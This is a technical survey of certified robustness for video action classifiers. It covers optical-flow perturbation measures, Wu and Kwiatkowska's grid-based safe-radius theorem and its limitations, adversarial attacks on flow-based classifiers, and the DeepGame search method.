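# Certified robustness of video classifiers to changes in motion, brightness and rotation

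## Video classifiers, nuisance transformations and what a certificate proves

A video classifier is a program that assigns a label to a clip, usually the name of the action in it. Most are neural networks. As with image classifiers, someone who knows the network can often change its label by altering pixels too slightly for a viewer to notice. An input altered this way is called an adversarial example. The label can also change without an attack, for example when the light in a room gets brighter or a hand-held camera tilts by two degrees. Changes like these, which should not affect the label, are called nuisance transformations.

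Testing can find errors of this kind but cannot show that none remain. A certificate can, but only for an exactly stated set of videos, called the perturbation set. It is a proof that the classifier gives every video in that set the same label. Most research on such proofs has dealt with still images. Wu and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Robustness Guarantees for Deep Neural Networks on Videos*, published at CVPR 2020, extended them to video networks and measured a change by its effect on the apparent motion in the clip.

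### Clips as arrays, and two kinds of network

A network receives a video as an array of numbers with four dimensions: frames, width, height and colour channels. Ten colour frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain 1,505,280 numbers, each normally between 0 and 255.

Much of the work on certificates for video uses *UCF101* (Soomro, Zamir and Shah, 2012), a collection of 13,320 YouTube clips in 101 action classes, from archery to writing on a board. The clips run at 25 frames per second, measure 320 by 240 pixels and last 7.21 seconds on average. Each class has 25 groups of four to seven clips, and the clips within a group share features such as the background or the actor. If clips from one group land in both the training and the test set, a network can score well by recognising the background. According to *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016), the three recommended splits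 keep each group within one set for this reason.

In a CNN-LSTM video classifier, a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over an image, turns each frame into a list of features. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) then reads these lists in order, carrying a state from frame to frame. At each step, gates with values between 0 and 1 set how much of the old state to keep and how much of the new frame to add. Carreira and Zisserman (2017) point out in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?* that a network that merely averages its answers over single frames ignores their order, so it cannot tell opening a door from closing one. Their CNN-LSTM puts an LSTM with 512 hidden units on top of an image network, takes every fifth frame, and classifies the video from the output at the last one. Wu and Kwiatkowska's version takes one frame per second, passes it through the image network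 VGG16 and feeds the result to a single LSTM layer.

A 3D CNN replaces recurrence with filters that extend over height, width and time, so a single filter can respond to a movement. Carreira and Zisserman compared a 3D CNN with a CNN-LSTM. On UCF101, the CNN-LSTM reached 81.0% accuracy with 9 million parameters, and the 3D CNN reached 51.6% with 79 million. The CNN-LSTM had an advantage because its image network had been pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, while the 3D CNN was trained from scratch. On the much larger Kinetics dataset, with neither network pretrained, the 3D CNN reached 56.1% and the CNN-LSTM 53.9%. They then built a 3D network by extending the filters of an image network along the time axis. With Kinetics as training data and a second stream for optical flow, it reached 98.0% on UCF101.

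Wu and Kwiatkowska report 99.72% test accuracy for their CNN-LSTM on UCF101, which looks surprisingly high compared with those numbers. They do not name their split. Clips from the same group could be in both the training and test sets, which would help explain the accuracy, though nothing in the paper confirms this. Such overlap would also matter for certificates, because a network that has learned the backgrounds may be very confident for reasons unrelated to the action.

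The architecture also affects how hard it is to prove robustness. In a CNN-LSTM, a change to one frame passes through the frame network once but affects the LSTM's state at every later step, so any slack in a bound passes through the LSTM at each of those steps. A 3D CNN has the same number of layers however long the clip is, but each layer mixes neighbouring frames.

### Why pixel distance describes nuisances badly

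Research on images usually uses a norm ball as the perturbation set. It contains all inputs within a distance $r$ of the original $V$, or $\{V' : \|V - V'\|_p \le r\}$. The three common distances are L1, the sum of the absolute changes over all pixels; L2, the square root of the sum of the squared changes; and L-infinity, the largest absolute change in any single pixel. For a grey frame of 224 by 224 pixels, each distance is computed over 50,176 values.

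| Change to the frame | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel 5 levels brighter | 250,880 | 1,120 | 5 |
| Every pixel 5 levels up or down, in a pattern an attacker picks | 250,880 | 1,120 | 5 |
| A vertical black-white edge moves one pixel sideways | 57,120 | 3,816 | 255 |
| One pixel goes from black to white | 255 | 255 | 255 |

Few people would notice the brightening or the moved edge, yet in L2 both are far from the original frame. An L2 ball wide enough to contain the moved edge also contains every frame made by turning any 224 black pixels white, enough to fill a 14 by 16 patch. L-infinity handles the brightening better and the shift worse, but no norm can separate the first two rows. A ball that contains the uniform brightening also contains every pattern of ups and downs of the same size, so a certificate has to hold for all of them, including the ones an attacker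 would choose.

*Affine-Invariant Robust Training* (2020) notes that small rotations and translations give large values in all the p-norms, even though the image looks almost the same to a person. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) adds the converse, that a change with a small norm can remove an important edge and alter what people perceive, because the norm gives every pixel equal weight. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) offers some evidence in favour of pixel distance. It measured how far an image could change before people noticed, and the pixel 3-norm fitted best of the measures it tried, ahead of structural similarity and distances taken inside a deep network. However, it warns that its experiments do not support any of these as the correct measure.

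Nuisance transformations do cause errors. *Shift-tolerant Perceptual Similarity Metric* (2022) cites an experiment by Azulay and Weiss in which shifting images by one pixel changed an image classifier's top answer on 30% of 1,000 images. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (2019), Shankar, Dave and colleagues tested changes that occur naturally in video. They took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, plus up to ten frames on either side, about 0.3 seconds each way. Four annotators removed neighbouring frames that did not look similar to the chosen one. The researchers then ran 45 image classifiers and counted a classifier as correct on a video only if it classified every remaining frame correctly. By this measure, median accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on one of their two datasets and by 10 on the other. Extra training on video frames raised accuracy considerably, but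 the best model still dropped from 84.8% to 70.2% on the first dataset.

Those figures are based on the worst of about twenty answers, which lowers the score of any classifier that makes scattered mistakes. They also come from image classifiers working on single frames. A video classifier that combines frames might still answer correctly when one of them would be misclassified on its own.

### Sets built from a transformation

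A better description of a nuisance starts from the transformation, a map $T$ that takes a video $V$ and a parameter $\theta$ from a range $\Theta$ and returns an altered video. The perturbation set is $\{T(V,\theta) : \theta \in \Theta\}$. For brightness, $T$ adds $\theta$ to every pixel and clips the result to between 0 and 255, and the range might run from −5 to 5. For rotation, $\theta$ is an angle, and the definition of $T$ must also include a rule for filling in pixel values between grid points and at the corners, because a different rule gives a different set. The brightness set is a curve with one free parameter, whereas the norm ball around ten grey frames has 501,760.

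The number of free parameters depends on whether the change stays fixed for the whole clip or varies by frame. A lamp switched on before the recording can be described by one number, but a flickering lamp needs one per frame. A certificate that covers every flickering clip also covers the steadily brightened ones, since they are a special case, but the reverse does not hold. If brightness changes by at most ±5 in whole levels, a fixed change gives only 11 videos, and running the classifier on all of them is enough to check robustness. If ten frames vary separately, there are $11^{10}$ videos, about 26 billion, which is too many to run. A rotation angle can take infinitely many values even when it is fixed, while a horizontal flip produces exactly one altered video. A claim of robustness to brightness changes of ±5 is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which pixels and frames share the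 change. Wu and Kwiatkowska brighten all pixels in a frame together.

### Optical flow

Motion is harder to write as a map with one parameter, because every part of the picture may move differently. Optical flow describes motion by giving each pixel a vector for its apparent movement between two consecutive frames.

The standard derivation comes from Horn and Schunck (1981), in *Determining Optical Flow*. Let $f(x,y,t)$ be the brightness at position $(x,y)$ and time $t$, and assume that a point keeps its brightness as it moves. If it travels by $(dx, dy)$ in time $dt$, then

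$$f(x,y,t) = f(x+dx,\; y+dy,\; t+dt).$$

For small steps the right-hand side is approximately $f(x,y,t) + f_x\,dx + f_y\,dy + f_t\,dt$, where $f_x$, $f_y$ and $f_t$ are the rates at which brightness changes across the frame, down it and over time. The term $f(x,y,t)$ cancels. Dividing by $dt$, with $u = dx/dt$ and $v = dy/dt$, leaves

$$f_x u + f_y v + f_t = 0.$$

This single equation has two unknowns, $u$ and $v$. Suppose brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel from left to right, is constant from top to bottom, and falls by 20 levels at this spot from one frame to the next. The equation becomes $10u - 20 = 0$, so the pattern moves two pixels to the right. The equation gives no information about $v$, because a plain vertical edge looks the same after sliding along its own length. Measurements at a single point determine only the component of motion along the brightness gradient, a limitation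 called the aperture problem.

Horn and Schunck supply the missing constraint by assuming that neighbouring points move alike. They search for the flow that keeps both the error in the equation and the variation between neighbours small. In a region of uniform colour, their method fills in values from the border. Wu and Kwiatkowska use the algorithm from Farnebäck's *Two-Frame Motion Estimation Based on Polynomial Expansion* (2003), which fits a quadratic polynomial to the surroundings of every pixel in both frames. *Motion Detection in the WITAS Project*, by Farnebäck and Nordberg, shows how to calculate the displacement from these polynomials. If the local pattern is $\mathbf{x}^T A\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^T\mathbf{x} + c$ and it moves by a vector $\mathbf{d}$, the matrix $A$ stays the same and $\mathbf{b}$ becomes $\mathbf{b} - 2A\mathbf{d}$. The change in $\mathbf{b}$ gives two equations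 for the two components of $\mathbf{d}$, which can be solved unless $A$ has no inverse, as happens when the patch curves in one direction only. Because the estimates at single pixels are poor, Farnebäck's method assumes that the displacement varies slowly and fits it over a neighbourhood by weighted least squares. The method is most reliable for small movements, so it starts from a coarse version of the frames and refines the estimate at finer scales. The result is a dense flow, with a vector at every pixel.

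The flow is therefore an estimate, and two algorithms can return different fields for the same pair of frames. A change in brightness can also appear as movement. Adding 5 levels to the whole clip does not change $f_x$, $f_y$, $f_t$ or the flow wherever no pixel hits the limit of its range. But adding 5 levels to only the second frame raises $f_t$ by 5. At a stationary spot where brightness rises by 10 levels per pixel, the equation then gives a false movement of half a pixel.

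### Safe radius, bounds and certified accuracy

The maximum safe radius measures how robust a classifier is at a given video. It is the distance, measured over pixels, parameters or flow, from that video to the nearest input that receives a different label. Computing it exactly is usually infeasible, so methods bound it from above and below. Any label-changing video that an attack finds gives an upper bound, since the nearest one can be no further away. A lower bound is a certificate that every video closer than that bound receives the same label.

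One way to compute a lower bound on the maximum safe radius is to use the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much a network's output can change per unit change of its input. Suppose the top class leads the runner-up by 4 points, and neither score can move by more than 0.1 per unit of distance. The lead then shrinks by at most 0.2 per unit, so if the same limits hold for every other class, the label is safe up to a distance of 20. If an attack succeeds at distance 90, the maximum safe radius is between 20 and 90, and a better proof or a better attack could narrow the gap. Wu and Kwiatkowska use the same ratio, the lead divided by the sum of two Lipschitz constants, to decide how finely they must search. The bound is guaranteed only if the constant is a true upper limit. Estimating it from the steepest change found among many pairs of inputs may give too low a value, and the computed radius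 may then be too large.

A method that makes such a mistake is not sound. A sound method never certifies a video as robust when the perturbation set contains a member that changes the label. A complete method proves robustness whenever the video is robust. A sound but incomplete method may return "unknown" for a robust video. One example is interval bound propagation, which passes lower and upper limits for every number through the network layer by layer, and these limits tend to loosen along the way. Incompleteness leaves some robust videos uncertified, which is less serious than the false assurance an unsound method gives.

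A certificate shows that the label stays the same, not that it is right. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test videos that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate for the stated set. Suppose a network classifies 85 of 100 videos correctly, a sound method certifies 40 of those 85, and an attack within the same set changes the label on 30 of the other 45. The certified accuracy is 40%, the accuracy under attack is 55%, and the true share of correct and robust videos lies between them.

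### What attacks can establish

A successful attack proves that the classifier is not robust on that video, because it produces a counterexample. If the attack fails, we know only that one search, with one starting point and one budget, did not find a counterexample. The search may have missed one that lies between the points it tried, or the gradient may have led it away from one. Most of what we know about the robustness of current video classifiers nevertheless comes from attacks.

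*VCR-Bench* (Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest collection at present, with 30 video classifiers, 14 attacks and 10 defences under one protocol. Its main experiments use 100 videos from Kinetics. Attacks with full access to the network may change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255 and run for 20 iterations, while attacks that can only query it run for 200. For the 19 classifiers in the main comparison, the average success rate over all attacks, counted on videos the model had classified correctly, ranges from 49.5% for TAdaFormer to 76.9% for R(2+1)D, and is above 60% for 15 of them. Even UniFormerV2, which has the highest accuracy on clean videos (86.7%), falls to 27.0% under attack. Plinskiy and colleagues suspect that the way a network combines evidence over time matters more than its size or general type. They may be right, but with 100 videos the sampling error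 alone is around five percentage points, and many of the models differ by less than that.

Most of the tabulated defences give little protection. Against I-FGSM, an attack that takes repeated small steps along the gradient, the undefended models average 5.2% accuracy. Rotating the input raises this to 14.0%, the best result for that attack. Taking a median over neighbouring frames instead lowers it to 3.8%.

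The choice of attack makes a far larger difference. Two variants of one method, which differ in the perceptual measure they use, leave the same undefended models with 65.0% and 3.8% accuracy. An evaluator who ran only the first would have reported that the networks were fairly robust. StAdv, which moves pixels instead of changing their values as most of the other attacks do, succeeds on just 9.6% of videos. These networks may tolerate small warps well, or 20 iterations may have been too few. Plinskiy and colleagues themselves call the benchmark "not a proof that any particular video classifier is secure".

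The I-FGSM figure does put an upper limit on certified accuracy. If an attack leaves 5.2% of videos correctly classified within the ball of 8 levels, no proof method can give those models an average certified accuracy above 5.2% for that ball and those videos. The uniform brightening by 5 levels lies inside the same ball, and the networks may well withstand it on nearly every video. A certificate for the ball could not show this, but one for the brightness range alone could. The benchmark offers little help with that narrower question because none of its 14 attacks searches over brightness or rotation angle, and none of its 30 classifiers is a CNN-LSTM.

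## Measuring a perturbation by the change in optical flow

A certificate against changes in motion needs a measure of how far apart two motions are. Wu and Kwiatkowska use optical flow to measure this distance. They extract a flow from every pair of adjacent frames, change entries of those flows in small steps, turn the changed flows back into frames and run the network on the resulting clip. The size of the change is the distance between the original and changed sequences of flows, rather than between the pixels of the two clips. In her doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), Wu justifies this choice by noting that a flow distance reflects changes within and between frames at the same time.

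Let a clip $V$ consist of frames $F_1,\dots,F_l$. Extraction gives the sequence $O(V) = (o_1,\dots,o_{l-1})$, where $o_t$ is the flow from $F_t$ to $F_{t+1}$. A manipulation changes entry $i$ of a flow by a whole number of steps,

$$o'_t[i] = o_t[i] + \psi(i)\,\tau,$$

where $\tau$ is the step size and $\psi(i)$ the number of steps. A remapping $W$ then combines the frame $F_t$ with the changed flow $o'_t$ into a new frame $F'_{t+1}$, and together the new frames make up the altered clip. The maximum safe radius with respect to flow, $r^*$, is the smallest distance $\|O(V) - O'\|_p$ at which the clip made from the changed flows $O'$ gets a different label.

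Sliding a whole frame of 224 by 224 pixels one pixel sideways changes 50,176 flow entries by 1, an L2 distance of 224. Changing a single vector by 224 pixels gives the same distance. A radius of 50 over one flow therefore covers a uniform slide of 0.22 pixels, and also a 50-pixel error in a single vector. A slight camera pan is a large perturbation in this measure, much as a uniform brightening is in pixel distance. *DeformRS* (Alfarra, Bibi and colleagues, 2021) similarly points out that, for still images, a field of displacements has twice as many numbers as the image has pixels, so an L2 ball of such fields may contain only deformations that nobody can see.

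### A grid in place of the continuous flow space

The ball around the original flow contains infinitely many points, so Wu and Kwiatkowska search only the grid of flows reachable from the original in whole steps of $\tau$. The grid radius $r_\tau$ is the distance from the original to the nearest grid point whose clip gets a different label. If the ball contains no such point, they set $r_\tau$ slightly above the ball's radius.

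Any flow between the grid points differs from its nearest grid point by at most $\tau/2$ in each entry. If there are $n$ entries, this amounts to at most half the grid width $w$, where

$$w = n\tau \ \text{ in L1}, \qquad w = \sqrt{n}\,\tau \ \text{ in L2}, \qquad w = \tau \ \text{ in L-infinity}.$$

Wu and Kwiatkowska's Theorem 1 uses this to bound the true radius:

$$r_\tau - \tfrac{1}{2}w \;\le\; r^* \;\le\; r_\tau.$$

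The right-hand inequality is immediate, since a label-changing grid point is one of the flows over which $r^*$ takes its minimum. The left-hand one needs a guarantee that no label change hides between grid points, and this is where the Lipschitz constants come in. Let $s_c(V)$ be the network's score for class $c$, $L_c$ a Lipschitz constant for that score, and $A$ the class with the highest score. The step must be small enough that

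$$w' \;\le\; \frac{\min_{c\neq A}\,\bigl(s_A(V)-s_c(V)\bigr)}{\max_{c\neq A}\,\bigl(L_A+L_c\bigr)}.$$

The numerator is the confidence margin, the top class's lead over the runner-up. On the left, $w'$ is the grid width in the video, meaning how far the pixels can move while the flow stays within one grid cell.

The proof takes a grid point $g$ with its clip $V_g$, and any other clip $V'$ whose flow lies in the cell around $g$. Write $m(\cdot)$ for the lead of class $A$, the top class at $V_g$. A difference between two minima is never larger than the largest difference between their terms, so

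$$m(V_g)-m(V') \;\le\; \max_{c\neq A}\Bigl(|s_A(V_g)-s_A(V')| + |s_c(V')-s_c(V_g)|\Bigr).$$

The Lipschitz constants bound the right-hand side by $\max_{c\neq A}(L_A+L_c)\,\|V_g-V'\|_p$, where $\|V_g-V'\|_p$ is at most $w'$. Under the step condition, the lead therefore shrinks by at most $m(V_g)$, so no other class can overtake $A$ anywhere in the cell.

To prove the theorem, suppose the nearest label-changing flow is at distance $r^*$ from the original. This flow lies in the cell of a grid point at most $w/2$ away. The whole cell shares one label, so that grid point also changes the label. Its distance from the original is at most $r^* + w/2$, so $r_\tau \le r^* + w/2$.

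With a margin of 4 and Lipschitz constants of 10 for both classes, the allowed width is $4/(10+10) = 0.2$. If the nearest label-changing grid point is at distance 3, then by the theorem the true radius is between 2.9 and 3. If a distance in flow is treated for now as equal to a distance in pixels, a width of 0.2 in L2 over 224 by 224 entries gives a step of $\tau = 0.2/224$, or about 0.0009. Changing one vector by a single pixel takes 1,120 such steps. Even if each entry may only stay the same or move one step up or down, the number of grid points around a single flow has about 24,000 digits. The thesis counts one entry per pixel here, but a flow vector has two components and a clip of five frames has four flows. Counting all of these gives 401,408 entries and reduces the step to about 0.0003.

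### Where the margin runs out

The proof uses the margin of the clip at each grid point, not only that of the original clip, and the margin shrinks as the clip approaches a label change. Neither the paper nor the thesis works out the consequence, but a case with a single flow entry shows it.

Suppose the margin again starts at 4, with constants of 10 and a step of 0.2, and falls steadily by 16 per unit of distance, which the constants permit. The label then changes at a distance of 0.25. At the grid point 0.2 the margin is still 0.8, so the first grid point with a different label is 0.4. By Theorem 1, the true radius would be at least 0.3, but it is 0.25. The step satisfies the condition at the original clip but not at the grid point 0.2, where a margin of 0.8 allows a step of only 0.04.

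A finer grid does not remove the problem. If the label changes anywhere in the ball, the lead is zero at some point, and at the nearest grid point it is too small to guarantee the label across that grid point's cell. So the condition can hold at every grid point only if the label is the same throughout the ball, and the theorem then amounts to an ordinary robustness certificate for the ball.

The test still gives a useful one-sided guarantee. If the Lipschitz constants are true upper bounds, every cell whose grid point passes is safe, and a certificate can extend as far as these cells form an unbroken region. With a step of 0.02 in the same example, the grid points pass up to 0.22, so the certificate extends to 0.23, close to the true value of 0.25. However, this requires a margin check at every grid point, and the first grid point to fail need not be an adversarial example.

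### From flow back to frames

Distances in flow are different from distances in video, but the argument so far has treated them as interchangeable. Theorem 1 concerns flows, while the proof bounds $\|V_g - V'\|_p$, a distance between clips. Wu uses separate symbols for the two grid widths, and remarks that their relation depends on how the flow is extracted and lies outside the thesis's main focus. The CVPR paper also leaves the relation open.

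Closing the gap would require a constant $K$ such that two clips whose flows differ by $\epsilon$ never differ by more than $K\epsilon$ in their pixels. No such constant exists if the clips can be any two videos with those flows, because very different videos can have the same flow. For example, a still shot of an archer and a still shot of a piano both have zero flow, so their flow distance is 0, but their pixel distance is large. The VGG16-LSTM uses only the frames as input, so it can give them different labels. If a perturbation set contained every video with nearly the same flow, the safe radius of any motionless clip would be zero.

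The same problem affects moving clips, though less severely. Wu observes that brightening a frame leaves its extracted flow almost unchanged. The VGG16 network still receives the change in brightness directly, so a clip can get a new label even though its flow distance from the original is almost zero. Wu considers it an advantage that flow discards changes that do not affect the motion, but it would be one only if the classifier discarded them too.

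$K$ is finite if the remapping is a fixed rule that moves pixels. Suppose each new frame takes its values from shifted positions in the old one, using bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels, when a position falls between grid points. In a grey frame with levels from 0 to 255, moving such a position sideways by a distance $a$ changes the value by at most $255a$, reaching that maximum at a black-white edge. For horizontal changes, $K$ is therefore at most 255, and less if the frame has no edge that sharp. Dividing the step of 0.0009 by 255 gives about 0.0000035. The argument holds for flow distances with this smaller step, but a pixel of movement then takes about 286,000 steps. Neither the paper nor the thesis makes this correction. The thesis states only the remapping's inputs and outputs and gives no formula.

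A second problem is that the remapping can produce flows other than those requested. The thesis defines it to build each new frame from the original previous frame. Suppose a dot is at positions 10, 11 and 12 in three frames, so both flows are 1, and we want to change both to 2. The remapping puts the dot at $10+2=12$ in the new second frame and $11+2=13$ in the new third frame, so the new flows are 2 and 1. Building each frame from the one just made would give positions 10, 12 and 14 and the right flows, but then an early change would carry through to every later frame, and $K$ would have to account for that.

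In the CVPR paper, Wu and Kwiatkowska require the new clip's flow to equal the changed flow. The thesis drops this requirement from its definition of the grid radius. Every changed flow then yields a clip, but the radius measures the requested movement, which may differ from the movement in the clip. If the requirement is kept, many changed flows have no matching clip. Five grey frames of 224 by 224 pixels contain 250,880 numbers, and their four flows contain 401,408. A smooth function from the smaller space to the larger one cannot fill a ball there, so almost no point in the ball is the flow of a video. Under the requirement, the proof therefore fails when it moves from a label-changing flow to the nearest grid point, because that grid point may have no clip to classify.

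*Towards Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Optical Flow Networks* (2021) shows that an attacker can make networks that estimate flow produce any target field. This only seems to contradict the previous point, because those networks compare two frames at a time. Two frames leave far more freedom than a sequence, in which every inner frame has to fit the flow before it and the flow after it. However, if a change to the images can produce any flow, the flow distance may be enormous even when the pixels have hardly changed, and a certificate for flows within a given radius would not cover that clip.

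### The videos that a flow certificate covers

A flow certificate of radius $r$ can only refer to the set

$$\{\,W(V,\;O(V)+\delta)\;:\;\|\delta\|_p < r\,\}.$$

These are the clips that keep the original first frame and in which each later frame is the original previous frame with its pixels moved along vectors close to the measured ones. This description follows from the definitions but appears in neither the paper nor the thesis. The set includes jagged movements in which neighbouring pixels move in different directions. It excludes added noise, any change to the first frame, and anything that moving existing pixels cannot produce, such as an object entering the picture.

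The set of perturbed clips may not even include the original. With $\delta = 0$, the remapping predicts each frame from the previous one, and the prediction is imperfect wherever the flow estimate is wrong or a moving body uncovers the background. The experiments sample one frame per second. A hammer thrower moves a lot in that time, and Farnebäck's algorithm works best for small movements. A careful evaluator would at least check that the clip at $\delta = 0$ gets the same label as the original.

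*Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) describes Wu and Kwiatkowska's radius as valid "only for a finite set of neighboring grid points". Theorem 1 is a stronger claim, but while the relation between flow and video is unresolved, the 2020 paper's description is a safer account of what the published argument establishes.

Ruoss and colleagues avoid the problem by starting from the deformation. They work on still images, and their perturbation set contains every image produced by displacing the original's pixels by a permitted vector field, with bilinear interpolation. A zero field returns the original, and every permitted field yields an image. No pixel may move further than $\delta$, and the vectors of neighbouring pixels may differ by at most $\gamma$ in each component. Shifting the whole image by one pixel gives $\delta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$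 at any image size, whereas the L2 norm of the field would be 224 for a 224 × 224 frame. The limit $\gamma$ also excludes jagged fields, which can make an image look broken even if no pixel moves more than one place.

A small example from the same paper shows how much this second limit can help a proof. A network takes as input two neighbouring pixels with values 0 and 0.5, each of which may move by up to half a pixel in each direction. To certify the label, the proof must show that the correct output stays above the other one. If the two vectors can vary independently, the best lower bound the proof finds on the difference between the outputs is −0.125, which is too low to certify the label. If the vectors may differ by no more than 0.25, the bound rises to 0.0625 and the proof succeeds.

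Ruoss and colleagues test their method on the small images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, not on video. One could apply their definition to a clip by warping each frame with its own field, and $\delta$ would then bound how far each pixel moves from its true position. The certificate would cover displaced frames and would not require extracting a flow. The definition suits rotation poorly, because even a small angle moves pixels far from the centre a long way, and they recommend specialised methods for it.

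### Classifiers that take flow as input

The gap between flow and video mostly disappears for a classifier whose only input is the flow. Its scores depend on a clip only through $O(V)$, so Lipschitz constants with respect to flow apply directly, without remapping. A certificate of radius $r$ would cover every video whose extracted flow lies within $r$ of the original's, including the brightened ones. The two still shots would correctly share a label, since the network cannot distinguish them. Wu and Kwiatkowska's measure would suit this kind of classifier better than the VGG16-LSTM they used it on.

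Networks that take optical flow as input were common in the late 2010s as half of two-stream classifiers, which combine the predictions of one network that takes frames and another that takes stacks of flows. *Adversarial Attacks for Optical Flow-Based Action Recognition Classifiers* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2018) attacks the flow network because, in the original two-stream work, it reached 83.7% accuracy on UCF101 by itself, against 73.0% for the frame network. The attacked classifier computes ten flows from eleven consecutive frames and passes their horizontal and vertical components as twenty channels to ResNet-152, an image network.

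The attacker changes pixels rather than flows, so they need to know how each pixel affects the score through the flow calculation. Farnebäck's algorithm and TV-L1, another classical method, are hard to differentiate. Inkawhich and colleagues replaced them with FlowNet2, a neural network that estimates flow, and trained it further on flows from TV-L1. The chain rule then gives a gradient for each frame. Every frame between the first and last is used to compute two flows, so its gradient has two terms.

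Their simplest attack moves every pixel of all eleven frames by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the error. The strongest one changes the frame with the largest average gradient and tests the label. If the label has not changed, the attack recomputes the gradients and moves on to another frame. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on eleven-frame stacks from the first UCF101 test split. For the classical flow methods, the researchers reused the frames that the simple attack had produced with FlowNet2 and tested them on separately trained classifiers.

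| $\epsilon$ | FlowNet2, simple attack | FlowNet2, strongest attack | Frames changed by the strongest attack | TV-L1, reused frames | Farnebäck, reused frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74.01% | 74.01% | – | 69.61% | 68.94% |
| 0.005 | 25.74% | 3.80% | 2.94 | 65.34% | 68.26% |
| 0.015 | 23.63% | 0.78% | 2.37 | 58.66% | 60.34% |
| 0.025 | 17.83% | 0.21% | 2.15 | 44.27% | 34.88% |
| 0.035 | 12.90% | 0.08% | 2.07 | 29.76% | 28.01% |

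If $\epsilon$ is a fraction of the full pixel range, as its size suggests, 0.005 is little more than one level out of 255. Changes that small, in an average of about three frames out of eleven, lowered accuracy from 74% to under 4%. More than 40% of the strongest attack's successes required changing only one frame. When predictions were averaged over a whole video, accuracy still fell from 80.96% to 3.91% at the same $\epsilon$.

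Inkawhich and colleagues argue that fooling the optical-flow stream compromises the entire two-stream system. That is plausible, but they attacked only the flow stream in their experiments, and the frame stream might still determine the combined prediction.

Wu and Kwiatkowska use the Farnebäck algorithm, so the Farnebäck column is the most relevant to their work. At $\epsilon = 0.005$ the classifier lost less than one percentage point, and at 0.035 it lost about 41. The small loss at 0.005 is weak evidence of robustness, because the attacker optimised the changes for a different flow method. *Attacking Optical Flow* (2019) does find classical methods more robust than some networks. An optimised patch pasted into the frames considerably disturbs encoder-decoder flow networks, but has less effect on classical methods and on networks that refine the flow from coarse to fine scales.

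Small pixel changes can have large effects because the false movement from brightening only the second frame grows as the brightness gradient shrinks. Where brightness rises by one level per pixel, brightening the second frame by one level creates a false movement of one pixel. In nearly flat regions, the flow equation puts no useful limit on the false movement, and the result depends on how strongly the algorithm smooths over the neighbourhood. A flow certificate for such a classifier could therefore be sound and still offer no protection against noise of one level, unless someone also proves how much that noise can change the flow.

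Later attacks show that a perturbation can lower a flow classifier's accuracy without targeting the flow. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (2020) attacks classifiers that read colour frames. As a side test, it also trains a flow classifier on Something-Something V2, a dataset in which the motion matters more than the scene, and feeds it flows extracted from the adversarial videos. Accuracy dropped from 40.59% to 12.35%, although the attack was not designed against that classifier.

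*FeatureFool* (2025) uses optical flow only to choose the frames that supply its attack pattern. It takes the pattern from the frames with the most movement and applies it to every frame of the target video, without querying the target classifier. In one comparison on I3D, a 3D CNN, the attack succeeded on 72% of videos, compared with 66% when it used all frames and 59% when it chose frames at random.

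## Computing the bounds by a two-player search

Finding the exact grid radius would require running the classifier on every grid point closer to the original than the nearest one that changes the label. This is impossible with tens of thousands of flow vectors, so Wu and Kwiatkowska compute an upper and a lower bound instead. One search looks for label-changing clips closer and closer to the original, and each one it finds lowers the upper bound. Another search rules out small changes and raises the lower bound. They describe the space of possible changes as a game between two players who take turns altering the optical flow.

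### The game

The game starts from the flows of the original clip. Player I picks one of these flows, each of which corresponds to a pair of adjacent frames. Player II picks an entry in that flow and moves it up or down by one step $\tau$. The remapping turns the changed flows into a clip, and the network classifies it. The game ends if the label has changed or the flows are outside the ball being searched. Otherwise, Player I picks again, and the changes accumulate.

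The reward is the distance between the original flows and the final ones. Both players try to minimize it, so the game is cooperative. A player's strategy gives the probability of choosing each move, so moves may be random. The reward of an unfinished position is the average reward of the positions that can follow it, weighted by these probabilities. It is smallest when the players always make the best move.

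Suppose a clip has two flows with one entry each, and $\tau = 1$. Suppose also that the label changes if the first entry rises by three steps, or if the first rises by one and the second falls by one. Raising the first entry three times ends the game with a reward of 3. Raising the first and lowering the second ends it after two rounds, with an L2 reward of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. No other play ends with a smaller reward, so the grid radius is also $\sqrt{2}$.

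Theorem 2 in the CVPR paper states this in general. If $R(\sigma, s_0)$ is the reward from the starting position $s_0$ when the players follow the strategies $\sigma$, then

$$\min_{\sigma} R(\sigma, s_0) = r_\tau.$$

The reward cannot be lower than $r_\tau$ because no play can end at a label change closer than the nearest label-changing grid point. The players can reach that grid point by moving the entries to its values one step at a time. No position on the way is further from the original than the grid point itself, so the play cannot stop early with a larger reward. If the ball contains no label change, the best play ends just outside it, which matches the convention that sets $r_\tau$ slightly above the ball's radius.

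Because the players have the same goal, a single player who chose the flow and the entry together would get the same result. The theorem turns the grid radius into a shortest-path problem, but the number of grid points stays the same.

### The image version, DeepGame

The division into two players makes more sense in the work on images where the method originated. In slides for a talk, Kwiatkowska lists a first version from 2018 that combined a game with SIFT, an algorithm that finds distinctive points in a picture. *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) presents a fuller version with a public software tool, DeepGame. In this version, Player I picks a feature (a group of pixels), and Player II picks a pixel or colour channel within it.

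DeepGame can also make the players compete. Player II still tries to change the label with as small a change as possible, while Player I looks for the feature in which that is hardest. The value of the game then measures how robust the most robust feature is. Wu, who programmed the tool's lower bounds, gives the example of a small picture of a ship divided into ten features. In three of them, one change to a single pixel or channel alters the label. After one iteration, the feature that looked most robust had needed an L2 change of 2.38. After three iterations, the upper bound on the game's value had fallen to 1.75.

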